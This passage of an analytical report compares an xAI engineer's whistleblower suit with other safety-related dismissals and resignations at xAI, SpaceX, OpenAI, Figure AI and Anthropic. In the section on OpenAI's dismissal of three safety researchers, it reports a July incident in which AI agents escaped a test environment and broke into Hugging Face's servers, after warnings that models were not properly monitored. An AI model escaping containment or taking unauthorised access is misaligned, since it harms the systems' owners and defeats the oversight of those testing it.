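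The two versions may be compatible. The sources had left recently and may have been describing the months after Kim's dismissal. Musk could also have wanted a chatbot that tells crude jokes but refuses to help with nerve agents.

"Zero safety" can't be literally true of the summer of 2025, when xAI published a safety policy and its first model cards. The two summaries also don't give the sources' jobs, so readers can't tell whether they worked with Kim or Ba, or lost their jobs in the restructuring. The sources are only two of the dozens of people who left.

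### The finance executive's arbitration demand

In September 2025, the month Kim lost his job, xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's trade secrets. In the suit, xAI alleged that a senior finance executive who had spent three months at the company quit as part of a "corrupt bargain" to use its confidential information for OpenAI's benefit.

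In its answer, filed on 2 October, OpenAI (2025) said he left xAI because he refused to take part in or tolerate unlawful activity there, as he had set out in an arbitration demand. It added that xAI never gave him the information or financial control he needed to do his job. It also said he had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks after he left xAI.

OpenAI was defending itself against xAI and had since hired the man, so it had a strong incentive to describe his departure favorably. It didn't specify the unlawful activity, and its account doesn't connect his complaint to Grok. The result of the arbitration isn't public and may never be.

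The filing matters to Kim's case mainly because it suggests that xAI used arbitration agreements. An employee who goes to arbitration has usually agreed to it in advance, so xAI probably had one with at least one senior employee in 2025. This makes it more likely that Kim signed one, though he had joined the year before and may have had different terms.

OpenAI also alleged that xAI had its employees use personal messaging apps on their own devices for work. If so, some of the messages Kim needs may be on people's phones rather than on xAI's servers, and Ba presumably kept his phone when he left. Courts can order people to hand over such messages, but only if they still exist. OpenAI wrote that some former employees kept receiving xAI information on their devices after they left, so former colleagues may also have useful messages.

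xAI was already suing one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of downloading source code after accepting a job at OpenAI. A person leaving xAI that autumn therefore had another reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company, which makes Kim's cheerful post of 3 October even weaker evidence that he was content. There is no report that xAI has accused Kim of taking anything.

### SpaceX workers

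Eight former SpaceX employees have brought a case that overlaps legally with Kim's but concerns a different subject. In May 2022, Business Insider reported that SpaceX had settled a flight attendant's claim of sexual misconduct by Musk. In *Complaint*, Holland-Thielen, Abdulhak and colleagues (2024) say they responded with an open letter on the company's internal network, asking SpaceX to condemn Musk's "harmful Twitter behavior" and enforce its own conduct rules evenly. SpaceX dismissed all eight between June and August 2022, and they believe Musk personally ordered the dismissals.

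SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told employees at the time that the letter was overreaching activism and had made colleagues feel pressured. An employer can sometimes discipline people for how they campaign at work, even if it can't punish them for the complaint itself. Kim reportedly complained to supervisors, company lawyers and advisers, so xAI would find it much harder to argue that he disrupted the workplace.

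The eight sued in Los Angeles in 2024, and the case had moved to federal court by that August. Like Kim, they claim whistleblower retaliation under section 1102.5, wrongful discharge and unfair competition. But they also allege sexual harassment, which California law plainly forbids, so it is easier for them than for Kim to name a law that their employer broke. Unlike Kim, they are also suing Musk himself.

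Two other former SpaceX employees sued over physical danger and injuries at work. *SpaceX faces two new lawsuits alleging safety‐related retaliation* (Alamalhodaei, 2025) describes the case of Robert Markert, a supervisor who had worked at the company for 13 years. He says he warned leaders that part of the process for recovering fairings (the shells that protect a rocket's cargo) could "easily cause serious injury or death". He also says he complained that technicians sometimes worked 15 to 20 days in a row, and was told "the schedule comes first". SpaceX dismissed him in April 2025, a few months after the warning.

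The second, David Lavalle, was a plumber who hurt his foot, neck, back and wrist at work. He says SpaceX didn't accommodate his injuries and dismissed him nine days after he asked for medical leave for knee pain. He also alleges that his dismissal was part of a wave of firings of older staff. SpaceX didn't respond to questions about either lawsuit.

Like Kim, Markert says that managers put speed ahead of safety. Official figures give his complaint some support, since SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas recorded 4.27 injuries per 100 workers in 2024, compared with an average of 1.6 in aerospace manufacturing. His legal position is stronger than Kim's because danger to employees is the only kind of danger that California's whistleblower law expressly covers.

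These cases are weak evidence about Ba. SpaceX didn't own xAI when Ba dismissed Kim, and its rocket supervisors had nothing to do with Grok. Musk ran both companies, but Kim doesn't allege that Musk ordered his dismissal. SpaceX also defeated Blasdell, the technician who complained about test procedures, so it hasn't lost every such dispute.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program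 manager.

OpenAI told AFP that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). It told another outlet that it had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but it still didn't describe what the three had done.

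*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) includes the researchers' own accounts, which are more specific. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

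On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. They denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of a new model, and urged OpenAI to keep giving outside auditors proper access. They also said such abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI had apparently checked the researchers' personal phones. The company found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. The three say they never gave anyone outside the company confidential information. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

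OpenAI's explanation could be true. A company that lets outsiders examine its unreleased models has to trust its staff to follow the rules about what they may share. Disappearing messages also destroy the record that would show whether anyone leaked information. But many people use them for privacy, and using them doesn't prove a leak.

The timing is also inconclusive. All three had posted about AI risk in September, and Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". OpenAI kept them on for about three more weeks, which is some evidence that it tolerated criticism, but it may have done so only until it lost patience. Ba put up with Kim's complaints for nine months, which is ambiguous for the same reason.

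Kim's case differs from theirs mainly because xAI has no obvious confidentiality argument. The only outsider he says he warned was Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. If xAI objected to those conversations, Kim could answer, as Korbak did, that they were part of his work.

The lawmakers' letter, citing The New York Times, also describes a warning from two OpenAI employees. Months before the Hugging Face breach, they told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This warning is easier to assess than most of Kim's, and it was prescient because it identified the kind of weakness involved in the breach.

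### Other disputed dismissals

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The campaign group Demand Progress summarized the story in a press release, *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), which says she had warned that the feature would harm users and that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough. The press release omits OpenAI's denial that her dismissal had anything to do with the concerns she raised.

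The lawsuit most like Kim's is against the robot maker Figure AI. Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer there, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He says he warned executives that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that Figure fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct complaints. Figure says it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

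Gruendel and Kim both say they lost their jobs that September after pressing for more safety work. Gruendel's warnings are easier to connect to existing law, because a robot that can break a skull endangers the employees who work beside it. xAI would most naturally give the same reply as Figure.

Blasdell's lawsuit against SpaceX appears to be the only one of these disputes to have reached a jury verdict. The AI and robotics cases therefore do not yet show how a California jury would treat an engineer who warned about an AI model.

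### Resignations from Anthropic and OpenAI

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that people who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, posted a letter on X warning about AI and other global dangers. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected in The New York Times to the company's plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. Neither complaint was about discrimination or a missing weapons test.

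Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew much more attention. He was 27 and had worked for three years on the initial training of models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that he was leaving the industry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon said the safety work at both companies was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake. He argued that researchers see the dangers and carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

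Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. He stayed at Anthropic and said he believed the company was trying its best.

That exchange makes Ba's alleged remark that "AI will kill us all anyway" less strange, since Hubinger sees a serious chance of extinction and still works to prevent it. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about how great the danger is but disagreed about whether to stay, so a workplace dispute over safety doesn't show that one side is indifferent to safety.

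David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI is closer to Kim's. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

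Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, finding what goes wrong and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. There is no reported link between his resignation and the dismissals two days earlier.

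His essay helps Kim by showing that an experienced person at OpenAI, which has published far more safety work than xAI, also thought his company released models too quickly. Kim's general worry was therefore not eccentric. But the essay could also help xAI, because a judge may see complaints about haste at both companies as part of an industry-wide disagreement over policy, which California's whistleblower law doesn't protect.

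On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies. One reason to leave is that their presence can make a reckless company look responsible. But Kim could describe what was missing from xAI's tests only because he worked there, and if everyone like him left, nobody with access to the results would be there to object.

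### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees used to say much less in public. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, covers the aftermath and the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI accused him of leaking after he asked outside researchers to comment on a document from which he had removed anything sensitive. Two years later, Balesni said much the same about his own sharing.

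Two leaders of OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had also left that spring (VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). In June a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation (The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024)). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough (The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*), because it covers illegal conduct and many AI risks weren't yet illegal.

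That is the main weakness in Kim's lawsuit, and AI staff had publicly pointed it out more than a year before he lost his job. Kim may not have read the letter, but if he had, xAI might argue that he knew the law didn't cover warnings like his.

On 22 July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to OpenAI about its safety commitments, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). They asked whether the company followed the strict non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers, according to the text from Schatz's office. In August, another senator wrote about complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements might illegally stop staff from reporting concerns to officials, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the letter.

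The dispute is a reason not to assume that people who leave an AI company without speaking out agree with its safety decisions. They may be staying quiet to protect their shares. No reporting shows that xAI used terms like OpenAI's.

### Comparing the cases

| Person and role | Concern | How they raised it | Employer's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, xAI engineer | Bias, weapons, too little testing | Reports to supervisors, lawyers and advisers | None reported | Dismissed 2025; sued 2026 |
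| Two former xAI employees | Lack of safety standards | Anonymously, to a news site | Musk cited a restructuring | Left xAI |
| xAI finance executive | Unspecified unlawful activity | Arbitration demand | Corrupt bargain with OpenAI | Resigned; result not public |
| Eight SpaceX employees | Harassment and Musk's posts | Open letter inside the company | Overreaching activism | Dismissed 2022; sued 2024 |
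| Markert, SpaceX supervisor | Danger to workers | Warnings to company leaders | No comment | Dismissed and sued 2025 |
| Lavalle, SpaceX plumber | His own injuries | Compensation claims; request for leave | No comment | Dismissed; suit reported 2025 |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI safety staff | Monitoring of models; outside audits | Work with outside groups; public posts | Mishandled sensitive information | Dismissed 2026 |
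| OpenAI safety executive | "Adult mode" and child safety | Warnings inside the company | Dismissal unrelated to her concerns | Dismissed; reported 2026 |
| Gruendel, Figure AI safety engineer | Robots could injure people | Warnings to executives | Poor performance | Dismissed and sued 2025 |
| Coxon, Anthropic researcher | Race to superintelligence | Post on X | A senior colleague agreed | Resigned 2026 |
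| Robinson, OpenAI safety reports | Haste and culture | Magazine essay | Safety practices keep improving | Resigned 2026 |

The table can't show how often AI companies retaliate, because it includes only people whose stories became public. Engineers who raise a problem and get it fixed have little reason to go to a reporter, and those who lose their jobs and accept a settlement may have agreed to keep quiet.

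Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a 2024 column, describes a cycle in which a technology company supports a safety team, then loses interest and cuts its funding. Some team members speak out, and the company eliminates the team in a reorganization. The column's examples include Frances Haugen, the whistleblower at Meta, and Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. The cycle resembles what the two former xAI employees described. But teams that collapsed are easier to find as examples than teams that quietly kept working.

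Measuring retaliation would take figures that companies don't publish. Suppose that 40 of xAI's 200 technical employees had complained about safety in a year, and that xAI had dismissed 4 of them and 16 of the other 160. The dismissal rate would be 10 percent in both groups. Each of the four could truthfully say that xAI had dismissed him after he complained, but there would be no sign that complaining made dismissal more likely. If xAI had instead dismissed 20 of the 40, the difference in rates would by itself suggest retaliation.

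Employers can also have legitimate reasons to dismiss people who have raised concerns. A person can be right about a danger and still break a confidentiality rule or miss deadlines, and a manager can sincerely think a proposed test isn't worth the delay. Employers can easily invent such reasons afterwards, so it helps to check whether they treated other people the same way. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if it kept other employees who used disappearing messages with outsiders, as would Ba's if he kept other engineers whose projects were "not working out".

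A California jury may hear little of this. The state's rules of evidence generally bar a party from using someone's past conduct to show that he did the same thing again, though a judge can admit it to show motive or intent. OpenAI's treatment of Korbak has no bearing on Ba's motive, and SpaceX's treatment of its rocket staff has very little. Kim would do better to find other people who reported to Ba in 2025. If Ba also pushed out a colleague who had asked for stronger tests, that one case would be stronger evidence than all the resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic. If several others made the same request and kept their jobs, that would help xAI.
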